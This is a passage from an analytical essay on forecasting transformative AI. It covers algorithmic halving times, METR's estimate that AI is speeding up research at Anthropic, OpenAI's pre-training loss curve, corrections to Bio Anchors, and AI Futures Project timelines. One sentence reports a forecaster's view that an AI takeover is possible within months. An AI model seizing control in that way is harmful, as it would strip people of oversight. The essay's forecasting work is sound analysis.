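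The public scores can support a smaller change in rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a reading in which Anthropic's scores jumped once, with the release of its Mythos model, while the underlying rate stayed the same. He rejects it because the scores of unreleased models also lie on a steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. That increase is within METR's range, but this fit attributes some of the apparent change in rate to a one-time jump.

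### From overall progress to algorithmic progress

If overall progress doubles in speed while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must more than double in speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Cotra estimates that compute multipliers, Anthropic's term for gains in algorithmic efficiency, would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

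The formula for effective compute reproduces her range. The old rate of progress was c + a OOM a year, where c is the contribution from compute and a is the contribution from algorithms, and the new rate is twice that. If c has not changed, the new algorithmic rate must be 2(c + a) − c, or c + 2a, which is 2 + c/a times the old one. That factor is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute.

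The resulting halving time depends on the earlier one. The next table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier models in general, and that each point on the index requires the same proportional increase in effective compute.

| Earlier halving time | Now, if overall progress is 1.3× as fast | 2× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 months | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
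| 5 months | 3.1 months | 1.7 months | 1.0 months |
| 8 months | 4.5 months | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 14 months | 6.6 months | 3.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 22 months | 8.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |

At METR's central estimate, the slowest halving time is about four times as long as the fastest, down from eleven times. The range narrows because the less algorithms used to contribute, the more algorithmic progress must have sped up to double the total. The disagreement about the earlier rate therefore matters less if METR is right, which makes it more important to know whether it is.

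Time horizons offer a rough check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time of horizons at about 3.6 months, roughly half the earlier seven. If a 1% increase in effective compute still lengthens the horizon by 0.45%, effective compute must be growing about 170-fold a year. Fivefold growth in physical compute leaves a factor of 34 for algorithms, which implies a halving time of 2.4 months. The same method gave 6.6 months with the older trend. However, the 0.45% comes from models released in 2024, before developers trained most of their systems to reason at length. That training may have made horizons grow faster without a matching gain in effective compute.

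Cotra also estimates how much more research labour it would take to speed up algorithmic progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute follows its previous trend, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two- to threefold then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

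An increase of that kind would not help in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where only compute matters. So Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees METR's finding as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But he finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times the present pace. He also notes that METR's finding does not settle whether future algorithms will need ever larger training runs.

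METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves open how much experimental compute contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the extra progress. Allowing for the growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

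The current halving time is the same whichever input caused it, but future halving times depend on the cause. If much of the acceleration came from a one-time shift of chips towards experiments, it will fade when the company has no more chips to shift. A limit on research compute would also slow progress more if Tadepalli's account is right than if METR's is.

### A single speed-up from reasoning training

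A different explanation doesn't require any contribution from AI researchers. Since 2024, developers have used large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. The model attempts problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection that now includes a post on METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that each company sped up once, when it adopted this kind of training.

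On this account, the best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but only because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist points out that if the 2025 change came from AI doing research, on top of the earlier gain from reasoning training, the best score should now be rising four times as fast as it originally did, but it is rising only about twice as fast. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the assistants were not good enough then, so a similar change at Anthropic a year later does not require that explanation either.

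Independent measurements support the first half of this argument. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits, since most of them would have sped up before October 2025.

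The argument cannot address the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's staff saw that evidence and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though they allowed that other factors helped start it. Reasoning training may have caused Anthropic's initial jump, and AI assistance may then have kept up the pace as easy improvements ran out.

Future scores could partly answer the question. OpenAI's slope stayed roughly constant after it jumped in 2024, so if Anthropic's keeps getting steeper, reasoning training alone would be a poor explanation. A constant slope would be harder to interpret because, according to Cotra, AI has to contribute more each year just to maintain the faster pace.

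### The fall in pre-training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a record that leaves out reasoning training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). To calculate this loss, also called log-perplexity, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction.

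According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models gave the right token a typical (geometric average) probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of these 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

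It would be wrong to conclude that the halving time has become seven times shorter. OpenAI's chart shows loss against date, and Raschka would still like to see it against training FLOP. Even with the FLOP, a forecaster would need to know how loss responds to effective compute. Suppose it follows a simpler scaling law than the one Ho and colleagues used, L = E + K / (effective compute)^γ, where E is again the irreducible error and K and γ are constants. Effective compute then grows each year by

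(yearly fall in loss) / (γ × (L − E))

in natural-logarithm units. OpenAI has not published E or γ for its code.

If the loss is 0.8 and falls by 0.156 a year, and γ is 0.15 (a value chosen only for illustration), effective compute grows 32-fold a year when E is 0.5 and 5.7-fold when E is 0.2. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, the halving time is about 4.5 months in the first case and more than five years in the second. The same measured slope can therefore imply a halving time at one end of the plausible range or far beyond the other end, depending only on the unknown constant E.

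Some of the change may also come from timing. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI released two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. The loss began to fall faster when Spud appeared. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply what its researchers had learned in the meantime and use chips that it had not yet devoted to pre-training. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for further, larger training runs. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

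The record before 2026 fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If part of the 2026 drop reflects progress made in those years, the average over the whole period is more informative than either slope. Loss fell by 0.022 a year for two years and then by 0.156 a year for nine months, a total of about 0.16, or 0.06 a year. That average is 2.7 times the old slope and less than half the new one. Even so, part of it comes from physical compute, because OpenAI was also putting unused chips to work.

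Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer and harder to predict, uncorrected figures would understate the progress made in 2024 and make the later change look sharper than it was.

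Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. They attribute part of this difference to the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the curves are not directly comparable.

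Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed direction in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss did. In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Models can write as much as they need on the tests behind the indices, so a model that uses tokens better can score higher with almost no change in loss. The researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's models gained from lower loss and better token use in different proportions over the years, which would explain why loss broke from its trend while the indices did not.

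Kaplan describes the same separation at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but barely changed loss. Ivanov measured it in reasoning models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores did (95% interval 35% to 75%). Loss therefore captures perhaps half of the progress that matters for milestones defined by what AI can do, so forecasters of such milestones should rely more on the indices.

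### The range in late 2026

Frontier halving times from 3 to 14 months were defensible on the data available before 2026. The competing explanations change that range differently.

| Explanation | Frontier halving time now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has doubled the overall rate of progress | 1.2 to 3 months | More capable AI shortens it, and scarce compute or harder ideas lengthen it |
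| Each company sped up once, through reasoning training | 3 to 14 months, probably in the faster half | It lengthens if gains from reasoning training run out |
| OpenAI released two years of research at once | 3 to 14 months | Apparent progress slows once the stored ideas are in use |
| Algorithms follow compute | 3 to 14 months | It doubles, to between 6 and 28 months, if compute growth halves |

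The first row applies the formula behind METR's doubling to the whole industry, although METR measured only Anthropic. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure for all developers, the range becomes 1.8 to 5.6 months. The second row favours short halving times because recent estimates that cover post-training, such as Ho's 3.6 months, already include much of the gain from reasoning, so doubling the rate again for 2026 would count it twice. The third row concerns pre-training at one company and is compatible with either of the first two.

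Together, these explanations put the present frontier halving time between about 1 and 14 months, most likely below 8. The fast end now lies outside the reference values, so any conclusion that faster progress could overturn has to hold at one month as well as at two. At one month, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold a year. Nobody has observed that rate over several years, and it is more plausible as a brief peak than as a constant. The slow end matters more for distant milestones, because a forecaster who accepts a halving time of 3 months today can still expect one of 6 months or longer once compute grows more slowly.

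## Specific arrival years

No forecast of a single arrival year holds across the plausible range of halving times. If a milestone is several orders of magnitude of effective compute away, each of the five reference halving times gives a different arrival year. An influential 2020 forecast gave a date of about 2050, about twenty years later than its corrected versions, partly because it assumed that algorithms would improve slowly. Some newer forecasts extrapolate from what AI systems can already do instead of using a halving time, but this works only while compute and research effort keep growing as before.

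### Five arrival years for one milestone

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a milestone is 6 OOM of effective compute away, a gap chosen only for illustration. The wait in years is T = G/(c + a), where G is the gap and c and a are the yearly growth of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, all in OOM. In the table, physical compute grows either fourfold a year (c = 0.602), slightly slower than the recent trend, or about 1.6-fold (c = 0.2), as it might if chips, electricity or money became scarce.

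| Halving time | Wait, compute growing 4× a year | Arrival | Wait, compute growing 1.6× a year | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 years | 2029 | 3.0 years | 2029 |
| 5 months | 4.5 years | 2031 | 6.5 years | 2033 |
| 8 months | 5.7 years | 2032 | 9.2 years | 2036 |
| 14 months | 7.0 years | 2033 | 13.1 years | 2040 |
| 22 months | 7.8 years | 2034 | 16.5 years | 2043 |

(The waits of 3.0 and 7.0 years are fractionally shorter than that, so they end in December.)

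A forecast of 2032 is right in one of these ten cases. Faster progress would narrow the spread of arrival years but not eliminate it. If progress everywhere has doubled in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the waits with fourfold growth shrink to between 1.2 and 3.9 years, and the milestone arrives in 2028, 2029 or 2030.

Writing a as 3.61/H turns the formula into T = G × H / (c × H + 3.61). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the wait when the halving time changes by 1%:

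elasticity = a / (c + a)

If the halving time is 8 months and compute grows fourfold a year, making the halving time 1% longer makes the wait for a milestone 0.43% longer. The 0.43 is the share of effective-compute growth that comes from algorithms, which is 0.45 of the 1.05 orders of magnitude gained each year. The percentage doesn't depend on how much more effective compute a milestone needs, so it is the same for near and distant milestones, but the delay in years is longer for distant ones.

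If compute grows only 1.6-fold a year, the elasticity at an 8-month halving time rises to 0.69. Algorithms then have to supply more of the remaining progress, so an error about their speed shifts the arrival date more. The elasticity is also higher when algorithms improve quickly. With fourfold annual growth in compute, it is 0.75 at a halving time of 2 months and 0.21 at 22 months.

When the halving time is near 8 months, each month of error in it moves the predicted arrival date by about 0.3 years if compute grows fourfold and 0.8 years if it grows 1.6-fold. To predict the date to within six months, a forecaster would need to know the halving time to within about a month and a half in the first case and less than three weeks in the second, but even the narrower published intervals for it are about eight months wide.

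The waits in the slow-compute column also hold only if algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the waits are three times as long as with fourfold growth and range from 7.5 to 23.6 years.

Even an exact halving time would not give an exact date, because the gap is uncertain too. With an 8-month halving time and fourfold annual growth in compute, each extra OOM in the gap adds about 0.95 years. Varying the halving time from 2 to 22 months therefore shifts the date about as much as varying the gap by 5.6 OOM. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes the estimates of required compute in Cotra's biological anchors report as spanning more than 20 OOM, which would make 5.6 OOM a small uncertainty.

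### A forecast of 2050

Cotra's report, often known as Bio Anchors, is the best historical test of how much the halving time can distort a forecast date. Cotra estimated how much compute transformative AI would require and when a developer could afford it. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she assumed that after 2025 the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would double every 2 to 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. Her overall median arrival year was 2050.

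All of that last range, 24 to 42 months, is slower than the slowest reference value. Cotra started from the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, and from a summary of an older study of six kinds of algorithm, which gave 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time for two reasons. Researchers could not work directly on reducing the computation needed for a transformative system that did not exist yet, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

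Cotra presented this estimate as tentative. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and expected some readers to prefer a shorter halving time than the published ones. She also used different values for different estimates of the compute required, reasoning that if the requirement was already low, there was less room to reduce it.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra's forecast was right about most of the difficult questions, including the importance of compute, and close on spending and hardware prices. But algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, not 1.3-fold as she had assumed. Her figure was too low partly because it drew on progress in matching AlexNet's accuracy, which was an easy target by 2020, and measured progress is faster on harder targets.

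Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. John Crox, who reran Davidson's takeoff model in 2025, puts that model's original growth rate at 2.5-fold. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 are closer to Crox's figure. Converted into yearly factors, they are 1.22 to 1.41 for algorithms, 1.32 for prices and 1.32 to 1.41 for spending, which multiply to between 2.1 and 2.6.

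Effective compute growth of 2.5-fold a year fits the forecast as a whole better than 3.6-fold, although the higher figure fits the years before 2025 better. Alexander describes the distance to be crossed as 12 orders of magnitude. Covering that between 2020 and 2050 requires average growth of 2.5-fold a year, while 3.6-fold growth would cover it by about 2042. For the earlier years, Cotra thought it likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020, and she expected a $1 billion run by 2025. If that rise took five years, effective compute would have grown about 3.8-fold a year.

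The sources also disagree about Davidson's median, which Alexander gives as 2043 and Crox as about 2040. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the settings Davidson chose. The difference may arise because a single run at those settings need not match the median of many runs with varied settings. Crox's corrections start from 2040, so that is the date to compare them with.

Neither forecast has strictly failed yet. Cotra's milestone was AI that could make the world economy grow by perhaps 20% to 30% a year, which could come well after AI that matches people at every mental task. Davidson forecast AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Alexander treats both as forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which makes Cotra's date look worse than it would under her own definition.

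### How much of the error came from the halving time

The forecasting formula gives a rough answer for Bio Anchors. The next table starts in 2020 with a gap of 12 OOM and replaces Cotra's growth rates, one at a time, with the later measurements Alexander uses.

| Rates used | Physical compute per year | Algorithms per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9× | 1.3× | 30 years (2050) |
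| Only algorithms corrected | 1.9× | 3× | 16 years (2036) |
| Only compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 years (2038) |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3× | 12 years (2032) |

Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. The table supports that, but correcting physical compute alone would have done nearly as much. The forecast's slow algorithmic progress explains 58% of the shortfall in growth, measured in orders of magnitude, if the original growth rate was 2.5-fold a year, and 77% if it was 3.6-fold.

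Even with compute growth corrected, the date depends on which halving time replaces Cotra's. With the same gap of 12 OOM and compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a halving time of 22 months gives about 2037 and one of 5 months gives 2029. A halving time of 2 months gives 2025, so if algorithms have improved that fast since 2020, the gap must have been larger than 12 OOM.

Crox's rerun separates the effects of the corrections in a fuller model, in which AI also speeds up research. The first of his two changes was to replace the growth of inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, which raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. This moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

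Crox's second change lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from Davidson's 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox judged that systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he estimated their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP. The second change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

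Crox's rerun gives AGI in late 2034 with Epoch AI's numbers alone. It gives 2030, his average across scenarios, when he also uses the new estimate of current automation, although Alexander reports 2030 as the result with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox credits faster growth in inputs with about half of the total change. Algorithms contributed a little over half of the increase in that growth, so the shorter halving time accounts for perhaps three of the twelve years between 2040 and late 2028. This split is approximate because each correction has less effect once the other is in place.

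The larger correction is also the less certain one. Crox says the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His aggressive scenario uses 10%, a smaller gap and no slowdown, and reaches full automation at the end of 2026. That date is now close, and full automation has not happened. His conservative scenario uses 1%, a gap of 8 orders of magnitude and a halving time of about 20 months, and reaches full automation around 2035.

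Crox's corrected gap, from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32, is 5.3 OOM. If compute grows fourfold a year from the start of 2025 and AI does not speed up research, the milestone arrives in early 2027 with a halving time of 2 months and in late 2031 with a halving time of 22 months. The correction made both dates earlier, but they are still almost five years apart.

Two other revisions of Bio Anchors show how easily the remaining inputs outweigh the halving time. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published three versions with shorter halving times than Cotra's. Two of them use the same halving time, 1.3 to 1.6 years. One has a median of 2036 and the other 2041. The five-year difference comes from hardware progress, the efficiency of AI relative to the brain, and the weight given to different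 estimates of the compute required. (The later version also allows for wars, pandemics and other disruptions.)

The second revision used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, expected a halving time of 1.6 years, shorter than Cotra's. But when Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, because they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and hardware prices to halve only every 4.1 years. Some of these forecasts soon proved wrong. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. The calculation still shows that a forecast can have a shorter halving time and a later arrival date.

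### Using a range of halving times

Hobbhahn also criticised Bio Anchors for using a probability distribution for the compute required but fixed values for the halving time and the fall in hardware prices. He thought this made the model overconfident, and recommended distributions that change over time. His own versions of the model kept the fixed values, so he widened his personal forecast by judgement.

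Alexander agrees that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered and let readers change them. Even so, her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, first published in 2023, comes closer to what Hobbhahn asked for. Its requirement is the compute needed to train a model whose scientific writing a human judge could not reliably tell from an expert's, estimated from a scaling law. The program then simulates the future many times, and for each simulation it draws three numbers about algorithms:

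- the yearly efficiency gain in computer vision, with a central value of 0.4 OOM and an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, which corresponds to halving times of 15 to 4.7 months;
- a multiplier for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI is than progress in vision;
- a limit on the total efficiency gain that algorithms can ever provide.

The multiplier's median is about 0.66, which lengthens a halving time of 9 months to nearly 14. Like Cotra, the model's designers expected slower progress on transformative AI than on image recognition, but they expressed that expectation as a range. The median limit on total efficiency gains is about 5.2 orders of magnitude. Efficiency growth slows as total gains approach this limit, and eventually stops.

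The model's median arrival year for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The late tail is much longer than the early one because growth stalls in some simulations. In those simulations, spending reaches its maximum share of the world economy, algorithms reach their limit, and a requirement not yet met then takes decades to meet. No halving time in the first table of this section produces a wait that long, because the formula assumes that growth never stalls.

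Epoch AI does not treat these dates as its staff's overall view. A different distribution for the halving time would move the median of 2029. The width of the interval is more informative, but the halving time may not account for most of it, because the requirement and the limits on spending are also uncertain.

### Extrapolating ability instead of compute

A forecaster can try to avoid the problem. If AI systems have been improving steadily on some measure of ability, the forecaster can extend the trend to the milestone without estimating how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

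Suppose an ability index rises by s points for each OOM of effective compute. Its yearly rise, r, is then s × (c + a). If the milestone is D points above today's best system, the gap is D/s OOM, and the wait is

T = (D/s) / (c + a) = D/r

The halving time drops out of the arrival-year calculation because its two effects cancel. A shorter halving time means that effective compute has been growing faster, but also that each order of magnitude (OOM) has produced fewer points, so the milestone must be more OOMs away. That gap changes with the halving time here because the forecaster infers both from the same trend, not because the forecaster chose a new gap to keep a forecast date unchanged.

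The AI Futures Project forecasts this way, although its full model still converts ability into effective compute. Its main milestone is Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecasters have changed their median dates for this milestone several times in 2026.

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
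|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Each median moved about two years earlier within the year, and the main reasons given did not include a new halving time. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) adopted a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, added three recent models, and shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

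That change shows the method's main weakness, which is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accept that perhaps no finite horizon does, so they added two measures in August. One is the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up that company's software engineers.

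A simple version of the uplift forecast uses only Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. His overall median is earlier because he also considered other methods.

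Here too, small differences in the inputs change the year. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, after an adjustment, imply a doubling time of 3.5 months and an arrival in late 2027. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because of how developers chose to take part. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would put the milestone in 2030.

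The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo found reassuring, but their results are not fully independent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. All three methods also set a requirement in the same model, so an error in its forecast of compute or research would affect them all.

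Each forecast still covered a wide range of dates. Lifland's 10th percentile for Automated Coder was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070. Kokotajlo's interval was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. A forecast that named a single year would leave out most of the dates either of them considered plausible.

### The surprise in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI had already sped up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. (METR attributed about 80% of a doubling to AI, and 2^0.8 is 1.74.) Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

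Unlike Bio Anchors, the AI Futures model used distributions for its inputs, but it still gave the observed result a low probability. Distributions protect against such errors only if they are wide enough and the model represents the right causes. The forecasters have proposed several explanations for the error but have reached no firm conclusion.

They also changed the milestone they emphasised. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose to use alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. By November, everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress, though their methods gave a range of dates.

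| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

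The earliest date deserves particular caution because it comes from the simulations that passed the filter, and in Kokotajlo's version fewer than 4% of simulations had predicted such a large speed-up. If those simulations matched the speed-up for the wrong reasons, their later predictions may be wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

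All these forecasts also depend on how to interpret METR's result. With the same 80% share, the low end of METR's range (1.3) implies that AI contributes a speed-up of only about 1.2. If part of Anthropic's gain was a one-time jump, extending the recent slope would put the milestone too early.

Other forecasters also changed their dates after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. He also notes that many sceptics remain. These forecasts concern different events, so they do not show agreement on a year.

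### Benchmark tasks and real work

Extrapolating an ability also requires a measure that corresponds to the milestone. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He compared the trends with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own employees use AI.

For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models in both settings, the ratios were only 33 and 41. He attributes the difference to benchmark tasks being tidier than most research, because a program has to be able to check the answers.

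A constant ratio would delay the milestone without changing the trend. Suppose the milestone is a task that takes one working month, about 167 hours, and the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for horizons generally. AI would then reach the milestone in about 10 months if the horizon starts at 26.7 hours, and in nearly three years if it starts at 12 minutes.

Naam argues that the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If real horizons double at half the benchmark rate, the wait from a 12-minute horizon is nearly six years. However, four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. He considers the possibilities that Anthropic is far ahead and that some of the internal tasks were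 impossible for anyone.

His objection is most serious for forecasts that turn a benchmark score into a task length and then into a date, as the AI Futures Project did until August. Forecasts based on uplift are less distorted by tidy benchmark tasks because they start from work inside companies, but they rely on what employees say about their own productivity. METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed rests partly on benchmarks. If Anthropic's models improved faster on well-specified tasks than on messy ones, the doubling may not apply to the abilities a Superhuman AI Researcher needs.

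### When a trend can replace the halving time

An arrival year extrapolated from a capability trend is independent of the algorithmic halving time only if compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at the rates that produced the trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project puts the current rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index at 15 points a year. At that pace, a milestone 75 points above today's best system would arrive in five years, whatever the halving time.

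The wait lengthens if compute grew fourfold a year while the trend formed but slows immediately to 1.6-fold. If algorithms keep their old pace, the wait becomes 6 years at a halving time of 2 months, 8.1 years at 8 months and 10.5 years at 22 months. The forecast again depends on the halving time, because it determines how much of the old trend came from compute. If algorithms instead slow in proportion to compute, the wait is 15 years at every halving time, a decade longer than the original extrapolation.

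In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project found that real progress was moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would push those dates later, before accounting for any help from AI.

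Help from AI changes the calculation in the other direction, and it can also distort the trend. Until August, the AI Futures model assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. If it was, effective compute had grown faster than the model assumed and each point of ability had required more effective compute, so the model would have placed the milestone too early. The forecasters corrected this once they judged that AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

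Whether an extrapolation avoids the problem therefore depends on how far ahead the milestone is. If compute keeps growing at its historical pace until 2028, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, a forecaster of a 2027 milestone can largely ignore the halving time and focus on how much ability the milestone requires and how much AI is speeding up research. Forecasting a milestone in the 2030s requires predicting how progress will respond to slower growth in compute, which depends on how much of the past trend came from algorithms.

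## A substantial probability within decades

Under moderate assumptions about the compute it requires, transformative AI has at least a one-in-three chance of arriving within 20 years at all five reference halving times. This conclusion holds by a wide margin when algorithms improve quickly, but at the slowest halving times, a somewhat larger compute requirement or a decade's delay in putting AI to use would lower the chance below one in three.

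The AI Futures Project combined a firm view about the long run with doubt about dates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Its forecasters still believed that someone would eventually build AGI, but said they could not confidently predict the year. The one-in-three claim is more specific than "eventually" because it has a deadline, and it has four premises:

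1. Some finite amount of effective compute would probably be enough to train transformative AI.
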